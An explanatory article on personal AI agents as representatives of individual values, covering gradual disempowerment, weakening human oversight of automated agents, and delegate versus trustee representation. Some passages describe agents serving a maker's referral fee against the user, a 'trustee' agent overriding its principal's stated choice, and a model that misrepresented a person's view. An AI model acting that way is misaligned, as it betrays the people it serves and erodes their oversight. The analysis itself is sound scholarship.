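# Personal AI agents as representatives of individual human values

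## Automated decisions and the people they affect

A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for one person and is meant to represent that person's values in dealings with others. (An AI agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running programs, making purchases or sending messages.) Banks, employers and public offices are handing more of their routine judgements to AI systems, as are their customers and suppliers. Even if each system does what its owner wanted, ordinary people may end up with little influence over the results. Some researchers see personal agents as a safeguard against this danger.

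### Decision loops

In an automated decision loop, AI systems observe, decide and act repeatedly, with no person approving each step. In consumer lending, for example, someone applies for a loan on a bank's website, a model estimates the chance of default from the form and the credit file, and software approves, prices or refuses the loan within seconds. Months later, the record of repayments and missed payments becomes data for the next version of the model. Upstart, an American company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that it fully automates more than 90% of its loans, "with no human intervention by Upstart". PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives a figure of 91% for the third quarter of 2025. The quote refers only to intervention by Upstart, so staff at the lending bank may still review applications.

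A loan decision can involve several automated systems besides the bank's. The firm that sells the bank fraud scores runs its own model, the applicant asks a chatbot how to describe an irregular income, and the auditor's software picks the loan files that a human will read. Each system responds to what the others produce. Suppose chatbots start suggesting a phrasing that tends to win approval. More applications use it, the bank retrains its model on them, and the auditor's software soon classes the new pattern as normal, although nobody at the bank chose it. Something similar already happens in hiring. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* quotes an Atlantic article saying that young people write job applications with ChatGPT, personnel departments read them with AI, and nobody gets a job.

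It is hard to say how far automated decision-making has spread across finance as a whole. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found some automated decision-making in 55% of the AI uses that firms reported, but full autonomy in only 2%. The trade publication CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The two surveys can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because they asked different questions and "autonomy" can mean anything from drafting an email to moving money.

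Software development offers better measurements, because the vendor can observe the sessions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a developer's machine, and its default settings originally made it ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported in February that users with fewer than 50 past sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

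That example covers only one product in one trade. Across Anthropic's wider traffic, 73% of tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command) appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model made those classifications, and the company has limited information about what its customers build on top of its models. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that people are no longer involved.

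### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks what would happen if AI systems took over most of a society's work. It argues that people would slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaced the human participation that kept them responsive to people. This could happen without any AI rebelling and without anyone noticing. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report experiments.

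According to the paper, institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a government that orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on the troops to obey. A firm needs workers who turn up and customers with wages to spend. Songs, stories and beliefs spread only if people find them worth passing on. Nobody designed this dependence to protect people, and it has never been absent long enough to show how much protection it provides.

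*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, disputes this starting point. It cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. This finding is evidence against the view that institutions already serve people well. It is weaker evidence against the argument Kulveit and colleagues make, since they say in a footnote that they do not claim present systems are just, only that these systems have some alignment with human wishes, which they could lose.

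Next, if AI systems do people's work better or more cheaply, employers, armies and ministries can manage with fewer people, and people lose the protection that came from being needed. The influence people exert deliberately also weakens, because a strike only puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers, and consumer choice requires an income. The change would probably come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone.

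The best evidence for this link comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also make this comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that a government drawing its revenue from AI capital would likewise lose its incentive to look after people. The paper adds that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries support the narrower conclusion that a government with its own income can be generous to its citizens and still give them very little say. This historical evidence is only an analogy, since no state has yet lived off AI.

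The paper adds that AI may make existing faults worse. If a system already rewards something that is bad for people, a stronger optimiser will pursue that reward more effectively. For example, a video service that earns money from hours watched will use it to get people to watch for longer, even when they would have preferred to do something else.

The three domains then reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need workers spend money to shape regulation, looser regulation speeds up adoption, and a culture full of machine-made content changes what people vote for and buy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the chain because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It argues that a misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, then misaligned economic regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which feeds back into culture. It treats the effects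 of social media recommendation algorithms on politics as proof that this is already happening, but cites only one work, from 2014, which is weak support for a claim about whole societies.

Each of these influences exists, but it is conjecture that they compound, and this is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that reinforces the risk but none that checks it. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He thinks it is poor sociology to imagine a population becoming irrelevant without serious opposition, and he expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheavals. This is a good objection for the early years, when people can still withhold their labour and their votes still count. It is less convincing for later years, because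 the argument expects those means of resistance to weaken. Much therefore depends on timing, and neither side has a model that could settle it.

The last link, from lost influence to a permanent catastrophe, is the most speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard, under which permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence and, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI is not enough, since people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules and the authority under which others make them. Kulveit and colleagues say that the process "could" become effectively irreversible. They give reasons to take that seriously but no basis for calculating a probability.

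### Drift without a faulty part

Even someone who doubts the catastrophe can accept a more modest problem, system-level value drift. This happens when what a whole system of decisions promotes moves away from what the people it affects want, even if no single part of the system is faulty. In the lending example, the bank's model might meet its target for defaults and the fraud vendor's model its target for catching fraud, while the chatbots get their users loans and the auditor's software finds few anomalies. An engineer who checked each component would find no fault. Yet over some years, credit could move towards people whose lives produce tidy data, and a fruit picker with irregular wages who has always paid her debts could stop getting offers.

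Drift differs from the more familiar picture of a misaligned AI, in which a single system pursues the wrong goal and engineers can in principle find the fault and retrain the system or shut it down. It also differs from a seizure of power, in which a few people use AI to get what they want at everyone else's expense. Courts or rivals might stop those people, but drift can happen without anyone planning it, and possibly without anyone liking the result.

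Drift and concentrated power are harder to separate than their definitions imply. Shareholders would presumably keep collecting the profits of firms run by AI, in which case the people who lose out are those without capital, and "disempowerment of humanity" is the wrong name for it. One reply is that owners would also come to rely on AI systems to tell them what their companies are doing, and could lose control of companies they still legally own. That seems possible, but it doesn't explain why people with that much money would fail to notice or act. It may be more realistic to expect both, with drift making it easier for a small group to take control.

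### A person at every step

Requiring human approval works as a remedy for a few weighty decisions, but speed and volume make it impractical as a general rule. A lender that answers in seconds will take customers from one that makes them wait days for a loan officer. At ten seconds each, a thousand actions take nearly three hours to review, and an agent can produce that many in much less time. In Anthropic's February figures, humans took part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Kulveit and colleagues expect human involvement to decline in whole institutions too, because their business would become too fast and too large for people to oversee.

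Approval also becomes a formality. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are harmless, so the rate alone proves little, but the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated checker, but the decline over a session is harder to explain by these limitations.

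People oversee an agent better when they review a whole plan than when they approve single actions. The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of single permission requests reject 39% of plans. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks more like a change in how they supervise than a decision to stop supervising. *Who's in Charge?* likewise holds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself disempowering. Being able to step in at the right moment seems to be what matters.

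Even so, someone who reviews steps one at a time, however carefully, will miss drift, as in the lending example, where each step was acceptable on its own. The right to step in also belongs to whoever runs the system, so a loan applicant can't stop the bank's agent the way a developer can stop her own coding agent.

### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who acts for another person an agent, and the person they act for the principal. The principal-agent problem is that the agent usually knows more about the job than the principal does, cannot be watched all the time, and has interests of its own. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only £200 more by holding out for another £10,000 on a house, and so may well advise the seller to accept today's offer. Commissions, audits, legal duties and the threat of dismissal all reduce the problem, but most of them depend on someone being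 able to tell good service from bad. The same problem arises with AI agents, because their training or their maker's business may lead them to put other aims ahead of the interests of the person they serve.

The bank, the fraud vendor and the audit firm are all principals in the lending loop. The applicant has at most a general-purpose chatbot that knows little about her and will not be there when the bank reviews her credit limit next spring. Kulveit and colleagues mention "AI delegates" among the remedies worth developing, though they doubt that loyal agents would be enough. The proposal is to give every person an agent that knows their values, follows those values as they change, and acts for them inside the automated decision loops that affect them, even when they cannot keep up with those loops themselves.

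## The argument for giving each person an agent

Some proposals for personal agents call for an adviser that warns people when their interests are at risk, while others call for an agent that bargains or even decides in a person's place. The proposals also differ on who should get an agent first and who should pay for it.

### What the agent would do

Kulveit and colleagues sort responses to gradual disempowerment into four kinds: measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI systems, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole systems such as an economy or a state. They regard limits on AI as a stopgap. They include "AI delegates", which would argue for people's interests, among the ways to strengthen people's influence. The paper covers this idea in only a line or two and leaves open who would build such agents.

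Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives personal agents a much larger role. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he writes that "the problem would be mostly resolved if people had aligned AI representatives". The intelligence curse is the incentive for institutions to stop investing in people they no longer need. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and calls its contents quick guesses.

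Greenblatt's reasoning starts from the power people still have, such as savings, shares and votes. A good enough agent could invest a person's money as well as anyone else invests theirs. AI safety researchers call this strategy stealing, the idea that if a strategy works for a powerful actor, others can copy it on a smaller scale. The agent would also warn its principal when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government, and it would point out choices that the principal might reconsider on reflection. People could turn such advice off. Good agents would have to arrive before people lose that power, and Greenblatt isn't sure they will. The research group Forethought describes more modest advisers in *Design Sketches* (2026), including a recommender system that serves a user's considered values instead of short-term engagement.

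Greenblatt wants a law or an industry norm, which he calls mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning, to give people better agents. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. AI companies would have to let outsiders retrain their models, with enough access to change the models' goals. Inspectors could check that the access was genuine, or the companies could place their models with secure third parties that would provide it. Other firms could then sell differently aligned versions of the same model and compete to serve users best, much as several web browsers are built on Chromium. The AI companies could earn roughly what they earn now, but they could no longer control the agents through their terms of service, apart from safeguards against uses such as bioweapons. Greenblatt would also like companies to release new models more often, so that the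 public's agents don't fall far behind the ones the companies use internally.

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes an agent that negotiates on a person's behalf. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He calls the agent a personal advocate and "a fiduciary extension of yourself", which implies that it must put the interests of the person it represents first. It would learn what that person values from long conversations and adjustable settings, and update its picture as the person changed. It would then make deals with other people's agents over matters such as noise and traffic, which people don't have time to negotiate themselves. Agents could also bargain as a group. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree on a common price almost at once. The idea has some public funding.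 Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes a world of many agents that act as people's "faithful representatives".

The writer Gwern Branwen goes furthest in making the agent resemble its principal. *Guardian Angels* (2026) describes a digital twin, a model trained to answer and choose as one particular person would, which keeps learning from that person's writing and corrections. The principal decides what is worth doing, like the chair of a company board, and the guardian angel does it with the help of other agents. It also screens incoming messages for manipulation. Branwen tells of a great-aunt who received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself on the phone and let her daughter screen everything, and expects to be in a similar position within a few years, once AI systems run the scams.

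Branwen lays down three principles. The first, enhancement rather than replacement, is that the agent must make the person it represents more capable and must not become a way for others to replace them. The second, mental sovereignty, forbids the agent to steer the person in any direction that doesn't come from them. The third, self-actualization, is that the agent should help people develop their own ideals and personality, because a copy of someone's half-formed preferences would only hold them in place. The last two could conflict in practice, since helping someone develop involves some influence over them, and it may be hard to tell whether the direction came from the person or the agent.

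Branwen also claims that guardian angels could keep some version of humans in the loop where decisions have become too fast for people to make themselves. A "Congress GA" that had learned the views of every member of the US Congress could simulate a debate among them within minutes, or the members' own agents could hold an emergency debate while the members slept. Military officers' agents could similarly supervise drones, consulting the officers only when unsure.

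In both cases, a prediction of the person takes part in the person's place. Branwen's proposal allows for this by requiring either that the agents rarely need to consult their principals, or that the principals can catch up and correct mistakes before events have gone too far. Members of Congress could probably repeal a bad emergency measure the next morning, but a missile strike on the wrong building can't be undone, so the claim is much weaker for the military example. It is also untested in both settings. Branwen's prototype is a model trained on one writer's archive, and the first goal is for it to write an essay that he would publish without heavy revision.

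### Handing over decisions in stages

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, say more than the others about how a person might hand decisions over. Their "avatar" is a persistent personal agent that represents a user's goals, values and constraints across tasks. For example, if a work trip clashes with a parent-teacher meeting that the user promised to attend weeks ago, the avatar looks for a later departure, and brings the conflict back to the user if neither commitment can move. The paper sets out four levels:

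- L0, human-for-the-loop: the agent automates fragments of a task, and the user carries out and decides everything else.
- L1, human-in-the-loop: the agent completes longer stretches of work, but the user makes the key decisions and checks the results.
- L2, human-on-the-loop: the agent takes routine decisions, and the user steps in at a few checkpoints.
- L3, human-out-of-the-loop: the agent handles everything in an agreed area, and the user audits it afterwards, settles disputes and changes its policy.

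The same agent can work at L3 for calendar bookings and L1 for investments, and the user can take back authority at every level. Current products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots pursue a user's goals over time but return to the user for important decisions. The paper treats these products as a step from L1 towards L2.

To measure progress, Wu and colleagues propose an Agentic Oversight Index, AOI = U − λP. U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the human effort spent supervising the agent, as a share of the effort the task would take without one, and λ is the weight given to that effort. If U is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, an agent whose supervision takes a fifth of the original effort (P = 0.2) scores 0.5, and one whose supervision takes 40% more effort than the original task (P = 1.4) scores −0.1.

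The index is a sensible way to identify agents that need constant supervision. But at any given level of delivered value, more human involvement always lowers the score, even when users are spending that time on the consequential decisions the paper says they should control. A company that designed its agents to score well would have a reason to move users from L2 to L3 whether or not they wanted to move.

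### Who would pay

Greenblatt does not say in the post who would pay for the agents. In a reply, one reader asks who would cover computing costs for people who can no longer earn money from their work, and how a central system that paid those costs would avoid capture by the government or companies running it.

Krier gives the most detailed answer to how people who can't afford an agent could get one. Governments or charities could provide basic agents, much as public defenders represent criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Another option is a voucher, like Sweden's school vouchers, that would give people generous credits to use agents for voting, health care and education, but none for parking disputes. Krier sees a problem with this because an official would have to decide which uses were essential, so he also suggests giving everyone an allowance of computing power to use as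 they like. He expects the cost to fall towards zero as the technology becomes common, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

Branwen would begin with people who can pay, such as chief executives, researchers and other heavy users. A guardian angel should cost them more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, and cheaper versions would follow. Branwen has founded a start-up to build guardian angels, so he has a stake in the idea. He cites an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms improved about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the whole cost fell at that rate, $1,000 a month would become about $37 after three years. However, the agents working for banks and governments would become cheaper too, and those buyers could spend the savings on stronger ones. The phone comparison has the same weakness, because a phone does much the same job whoever owns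 it, while a negotiating agent can gain from being better than the other side's agent.

Two other proposals also leave the cost mainly with users. Wu and colleagues propose holding an agent's service fee in escrow until the job is verified as done, and letting users buy insurance against failures such as an agent misreading what they meant. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay series, imagines personal agents that cover their own costs by working in the economy, using their principals' judgement and local knowledge. The state would tax each agent's income as its principal's. This works only for people whose judgement buyers will still pay for, and they are not the people most at risk of losing influence.

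### The shared argument

None of these writers sets out the case for personal agents step by step. The five premises below are a reconstruction of what their proposals share or appear to need, and some of the writers would reject parts of it.

1. Decisions that affect people are moving into automated decision loops.
2. Such loops serve people only while people can influence them.
3. A personal agent can hold that influence for its principal, provided that it represents the principal truly, keeps up as the principal changes and stays loyal.
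4. No one's agent is so outmatched that its influence is nominal.
5. The combined influence of all the agents yields outcomes that serve people in aggregate.

If all five hold, giving everyone a personal agent would keep automated decisions working for people. The fruit picker in the lending example shows what goes wrong when one fails.

If human loan officers kept making loan decisions, she could explain her seasonal income to one of them. An agent might save her some paperwork, but it wouldn't protect her from anything new. The argument therefore depends on enough important decisions becoming automatic, though not all of them have to. The figures on lending and coding agents make this plausible, but they don't establish it for the economy as a whole.

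Automated lending might also serve her even if she had no influence over it. A lender can profit by finding reliable borrowers whom its rivals overlook, a law can forbid it to penalise irregular wages, and its AI systems might treat applicants well because their developers trained them to. In any of these cases she would not need an agent, so the argument for personal agents depends on the claim that such protections fade once the people who benefit from them can no longer defend them. Supporters of a single, well-intentioned AI and supporters of personal agents disagree about this claim.

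Suppose she does need influence and has an agent, but it misunderstands her. It accepts a bigger loan at a lower rate because she can afford it, although she hates being in debt. Another agent might have understood her perfectly three years ago but still be turning down the steady, dull job she has wanted since her daughter was born. A third might know exactly what she wants but steer her to a particular bank because the agent's maker earns a referral fee. All three could leave her worse off than having no agent, because the bank could say she had agreed to the terms. Even a perfect agent has no influence if the bank refuses to deal with it, so the argument also assumes that the agent has a right to take part in the loop or that there is a commercial reason to include it.

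A loan applicant's agent may represent her faithfully and still get her a bad deal. The bank's system could run thousands of simulated negotiations before making an offer and learn which terms her cheaper agent fails to question. She would be represented at every step but have little effect on the result. The same problem arises more simply if other applicants have agents and she can't afford one.

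Finally, suppose that every applicant has an equally good and loyal agent. Each agent helps its principal produce the tidy records that win approval. Once everyone's records look tidy, the bank learns less from them, so it asks for more. People then share more of their lives with lenders to get the same credit as before. This would be system-level value drift, even though no agent served its principal badly. Jan Kulveit makes a related objection to Greenblatt in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, arguing that personal agents help at the margin but that states and corporations are strategic actors too.

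Some of the proposals depend on the premises more than others. Branwen promises that a guardian angel will help its own principal and contribute to a society's defences, but says it can't solve larger alignment problems, so he doesn't need the claim that everyone's agents will together produce a good outcome. Greenblatt does need that claim if personal agents are to resolve most of the problem. He argues that people's agents could study how to keep a whole civilisation on course and pool money for the research. Krier relies on agents bargaining with each other within legal limits.

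The premises can also be partly true. An agent that got the fruit picker a fair hearing half the time would be worth having, though it would fall well short of what Greenblatt hopes for.

### One AI for everyone

The main alternative is to build the protection into the AI systems that make the decisions. If the bank's model, the fraud vendor's model and the applicant's chatbot were all based on an AI that cared about people in general, or that followed a good set of written principles, individuals might not need representatives.

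AI developers already work roughly this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. In constitutional AI, the developer writes down principles, and an AI system judges answers against them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) observes that such methods put "a centrally determined norm" into a single model for every user. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, which draws the principles from public deliberation rather than from the developer alone and can revise them as people's views change.

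The most obvious of several arguments for the rival approach is that people sometimes want things that are bad for others or themselves. A perfectly loyal agent for a slum landlord would help the landlord get rid of tenants. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI aim for competence, meet a fixed minimum standard of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to different values only above that minimum. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* makes a milder case for AI systems with "proactive prosocial drives", which would lead them to help society in ways beyond refusing harmful requests. If a company director asked for help with a product launch, such an adviser might point out a danger to customers that the director hadn't mentioned.

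Written principles are also easier to inspect than millions of private agents. A journalist or regulator can read a constitution, compare it with what the model does and campaign to change a clause. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, says this top-down approach is transparent and makes AI governance more legitimate and easier to control. Outsiders could not check a fruit picker's private profile in this way, and she probably would not want them to.

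A single system shared by everyone would also be more equal. No one would lose a negotiation because they had the cheaper agent, and the system could weigh competing interests instead of leaving the result to a contest. If it followed a rule against penalising irregular wages, a fruit picker would benefit without paying for an agent or even knowing about the rule. The argument for a shared system therefore avoids the two premises that are hardest to defend in the argument for personal agents, that nobody is outmatched and that separate efforts add up to a good result. But the shared system has to get the common values right and keep them right.

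Supporters of personal agents doubt that anyone can identify a set of values that all people share. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), if "human values" means the values common to everyone's preferences, there are practically none, because people want conflicting things. This is a good objection to an AI that claims to want what humanity wants, but it doesn't rule out agreement on rules for living together despite those differences, as most laws and political constitutions try to achieve.

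*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt apparent agreement about how AI should behave. Nearly everyone may say that AI should be truthful, but people have different ideas of what makes something true, and they openly disagree about how human an AI should seem and what it should refuse to discuss. The study concludes that pursuing a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus", and that merging everyone's ratings into one reward model can erase minority views. A minimum standard of accuracy and honesty is harder to specify if people disagree about what those words mean. Lawfulness is better defined, but laws differ by country, and requiring an AI to follow them doesn't protect people from bad ones.

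Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Krier objects that a central planner can't know what millions of people know about their own circumstances, such as how much quiet a household needs while a baby naps. This argument is weaker against an AI planner than a human one, because a single AI could talk to every household each evening and remember the answers. But it couldn't remove the conflict between that household and a neighbour who practises the trumpet, so someone would still have to decide how much each of them counts.

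Power is the more serious worry. *The Intelligence Curse* expects that alignment to "some generic concept of human values" would in practice mean alignment to a corporate statement or a political compromise. Whoever could edit those principles could change how AI treats everyone at once, and people who had lost their other means of influence would have no way to object. Krier adds that a failure in one centralised system would be catastrophic, whereas millions of separate agents amount to a large experiment in which users can abandon the bad ones. This is only partly reassuring, because he also expects many personal agents to be built on a few common models, and a fault in one of those models could appear in every agent built on it at the same time.

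A personal agent differs from a common AI less in its technology than in whose side it takes when people's interests conflict. One model could serve millions of people in different ways. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, for example, uses a questionnaire to measure how much a person cares about each of 19 values, works out which of them matter to a given question and steers the model's answer to suit. In a negotiation over rent, a tenant's agent would not reveal the most she could pay. An AI aligned to both parties might have both that figure and the landlord's minimum, and look for a fair rent in between. The tenant would do better with the common AI if she could trust its standard of fairness, but better with her own agent if the landlord had written the common AI's principles.

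Most of the writers combine the two. Krier compares alignment to a set of Russian dolls, with the law on the outside, the provider's terms of service within it and the individual's wishes at the centre. Branwen accepts that constitutional AI may suit widely used, superintelligent systems, but does not want a guardian angel to be under that kind of pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes both aligned institutions and agents that serve a person's lasting values. If someone said they wanted to live healthily, for example, the agent would ask whether they cared about the pleasure of moving or about their test results. Even *Align AI to Our Aspirations*, which sets a floor, leaves a broad range of choices above it to people's own values.

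Combining common limits with personal loyalty is more convincing than either alone, since it stops the slum landlord's agent from breaking the law and still gives the tenant an agent of her own. The common limits are the hard part. Krier leaves basic rights to democratic politics, which he describes as slow, captured and dysfunctional, and he hopes that personal agents will improve it. But the agents need courts to enforce their bargains and laws to protect their independence, so they depend on the same institutions they are supposed to repair. That could work if people get their agents while those institutions still respond to the public, but if the agents come later, someone else may already control what the common limits are.

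## What it means for an agent to represent a person

The argument for personal agents depends on each agent representing its principal faithfully, but the proposals differ on what that involves. Krier's advocate pursues what its principal wants, Greenblatt's representative also points out choices the principal might reconsider, and Branwen's guardian angel imitates the principal. These agents could act differently even on a simple matter, such as a vote on a local tax.

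### One vote and four agents

Suppose a town holds a referendum on adding £60 a year to every household's tax bill to keep the evening buses running. A retired electrician has opposed every tax rise for thirty years and has told his friends that he will oppose this one. He still drives, but his eyesight is getting worse and he will probably have to stop driving at night within two years. His agent could be any of the following:

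- A delegate does what the principal would choose now. It votes no.
- A trustee does what it judges to be in the principal's interest, even against his present choice. It works out that taxis home from his weekly card game would cost him about £600 a year, and votes yes.
- A digital twin copies the principal's behaviour, including his lapses. It probably votes no, but if the electrician usually forgets about local referendums, an accurate twin doesn't vote at all.
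- An assistant supplies information and carries out tasks but leaves the choice to the principal. It tells him what the tax would cost and which buses would stop, reminds him of the date, and he votes.

The first two terms describe how an agent decides, while "digital twin" describes how someone built it. A delegate could therefore use a twin to find out what the electrician would choose. But a perfect twin would also copy his mistakes. If he tended to misread ballot papers, the twin would sometimes tick the wrong box, whereas a delegate would still vote no for him. An assistant has some influence too, because the order in which it presents the taxi fares and the tax may change how he votes.

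### Delegates and trustees in political theory

Members of parliament face the same choice between obeying the people they represent and using their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that delegates follow their constituents' preferences, whereas trustees follow their own judgement. The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. After winning his seat in November 1774, Burke told the voters that their wishes ought to have great weight with him and that he should always put their interests before his own. But he would not give up his judgement, because a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

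Burke went against his Bristol constituents on some issues, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he had no chance of winning again. He withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. He may well have been right on those issues, but the voters could still get rid of him. A person whose agent acts as a trustee needs at least the same power over it.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, points out that Burke thought of interests as objective and impersonal. Farming or overseas trade can have an interest in this sense, and a well-informed politician might understand it better than a farmer or a merchant does. One person's interests are harder to separate from what that person cares about. The agent may know more than the electrician about taxi fares, but it can't learn from the fares how much a lifelong principle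 about taxes matters to him.

Pitkin defines representing as to "make present again", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers straightforward but inadequate as it stands. She advises preserving the tension between delegate and trustee, so that representatives can use their judgement and the people they represent keep their autonomy. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, similarly holds that a representative should act in people's interest while responding to their wishes, and should be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out orders.

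For the electrician, this might mean that his agent tells him about the taxi fares before the vote, then votes no unless he changes his mind. That works for a referendum announced weeks ahead, but in an automated decision loop the agent may have no time to ask him and must choose between his stated wishes and its own judgement.

### Matching the outcome

One possible answer is that an agent should act as the principal would in person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea mathematically. Under its definition, an agent represents a person if replacing the person with the agent leads to an equivalent outcome for the group.

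The definition applies to a group that reaches a decision over one or more rounds. Each member has a policy, which gives the probability of everything they might say in each situation. The symbol π* stands for the policies of the real people, and π̃ for the same set with agents in place of one or more of them. A mechanism, τ, takes what everyone says and produces the next situation, such as a draft agreement, until the process ends in an outcome, ω. A payoff function, Q, gives the value of each outcome to each member. The agents are equivalent to the people they replace if

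E[Q(ω) | π*, τ] = E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] for every τ in 𝒯 and every Q in 𝒬.

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, 𝒯 is the set of mechanisms under consideration, and 𝒬 is the set of payoff functions. In words, under any of these mechanisms and by any of these measures of value, the group does equally well on average with the agents as with the people. Since real agents will rarely match exactly, the paper also measures the largest gap:

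R(π*, π̃) = max over τ ∈ 𝒯 and Q ∈ 𝒬 of L(E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ]),

where L is some measure of the difference between two sets of payoffs. The paper calls R "representativity", although a lower score is better and zero means that the agents are equivalent.

A simpler standard would require an exact clone, which says the same things as the person with the same probabilities in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues think this is too strict, because some differences don't affect the result. It is also a poor guide to near-clones, since small errors can grow over several rounds. Jarrett and colleagues prove that an exact clone always meets the outcome standard, but that other agents can meet it too if some feature of what people say doesn't affect the mechanism. For example, if spelling has no effect, an agent could make all the electrician's arguments with better spelling and still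 meet the standard.

The experiment used records of discussions in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom looked for common ground on political questions, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement for the group. Participants then critiqued the draft without seeing each other's critiques, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people.

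Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the critiques with model-written ones. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters and another with 30 billion on critiques from 1,332 of the discussions, then tested both on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. To write a critique on someone's behalf, a model received the question, the draft, the person's opinion and what they had written about other questions. The mediator then revised the draft using the model's critique, and a separate model estimated how much the person would agree with the new statement.

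Critiques from models without the extra training significantly lowered the estimated agreement, whether they replaced one participant's critique or everyone's, while critiques from models with the training lowered it little or not at all. A much larger language model also compared the new statements with the ones based on real critiques. When an agent replaced one person, the difference between the small model without the extra training and the best possible score was only 13%. The difference grew to 30% when agents replaced the whole group, and in that case the larger trained model did notably better.

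The small difference for a single replacement shows how an agent can match an outcome without expressing the person's views. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator disregarded critiques that were far from the others, so what the agent wrote may not have mattered much. In the discussion of the wealth tax, one participant supported a tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small trained model agreed with the draft on this person's behalf and praised it for capturing the nuances, whereas the larger one kept the warning. If the mediator was going to disregard the warning, both agents would satisfy the definition, but only the larger one expressed what the person thought. People with unusual views are the most exposed to this problem, because a process that already ignores them gives the same result whether or not their agents express those views.

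In a referendum with 10,000 voters, one ballot almost never changes the result, so even an agent that voted yes for the electrician would nearly always leave the outcome unchanged. The definition can exclude that agent if 𝒯 also contains mechanisms in which his ballot matters more, such as a committee of three. But the experiment used only one mediator, so it doesn't show that the same agents would represent people well under other procedures.

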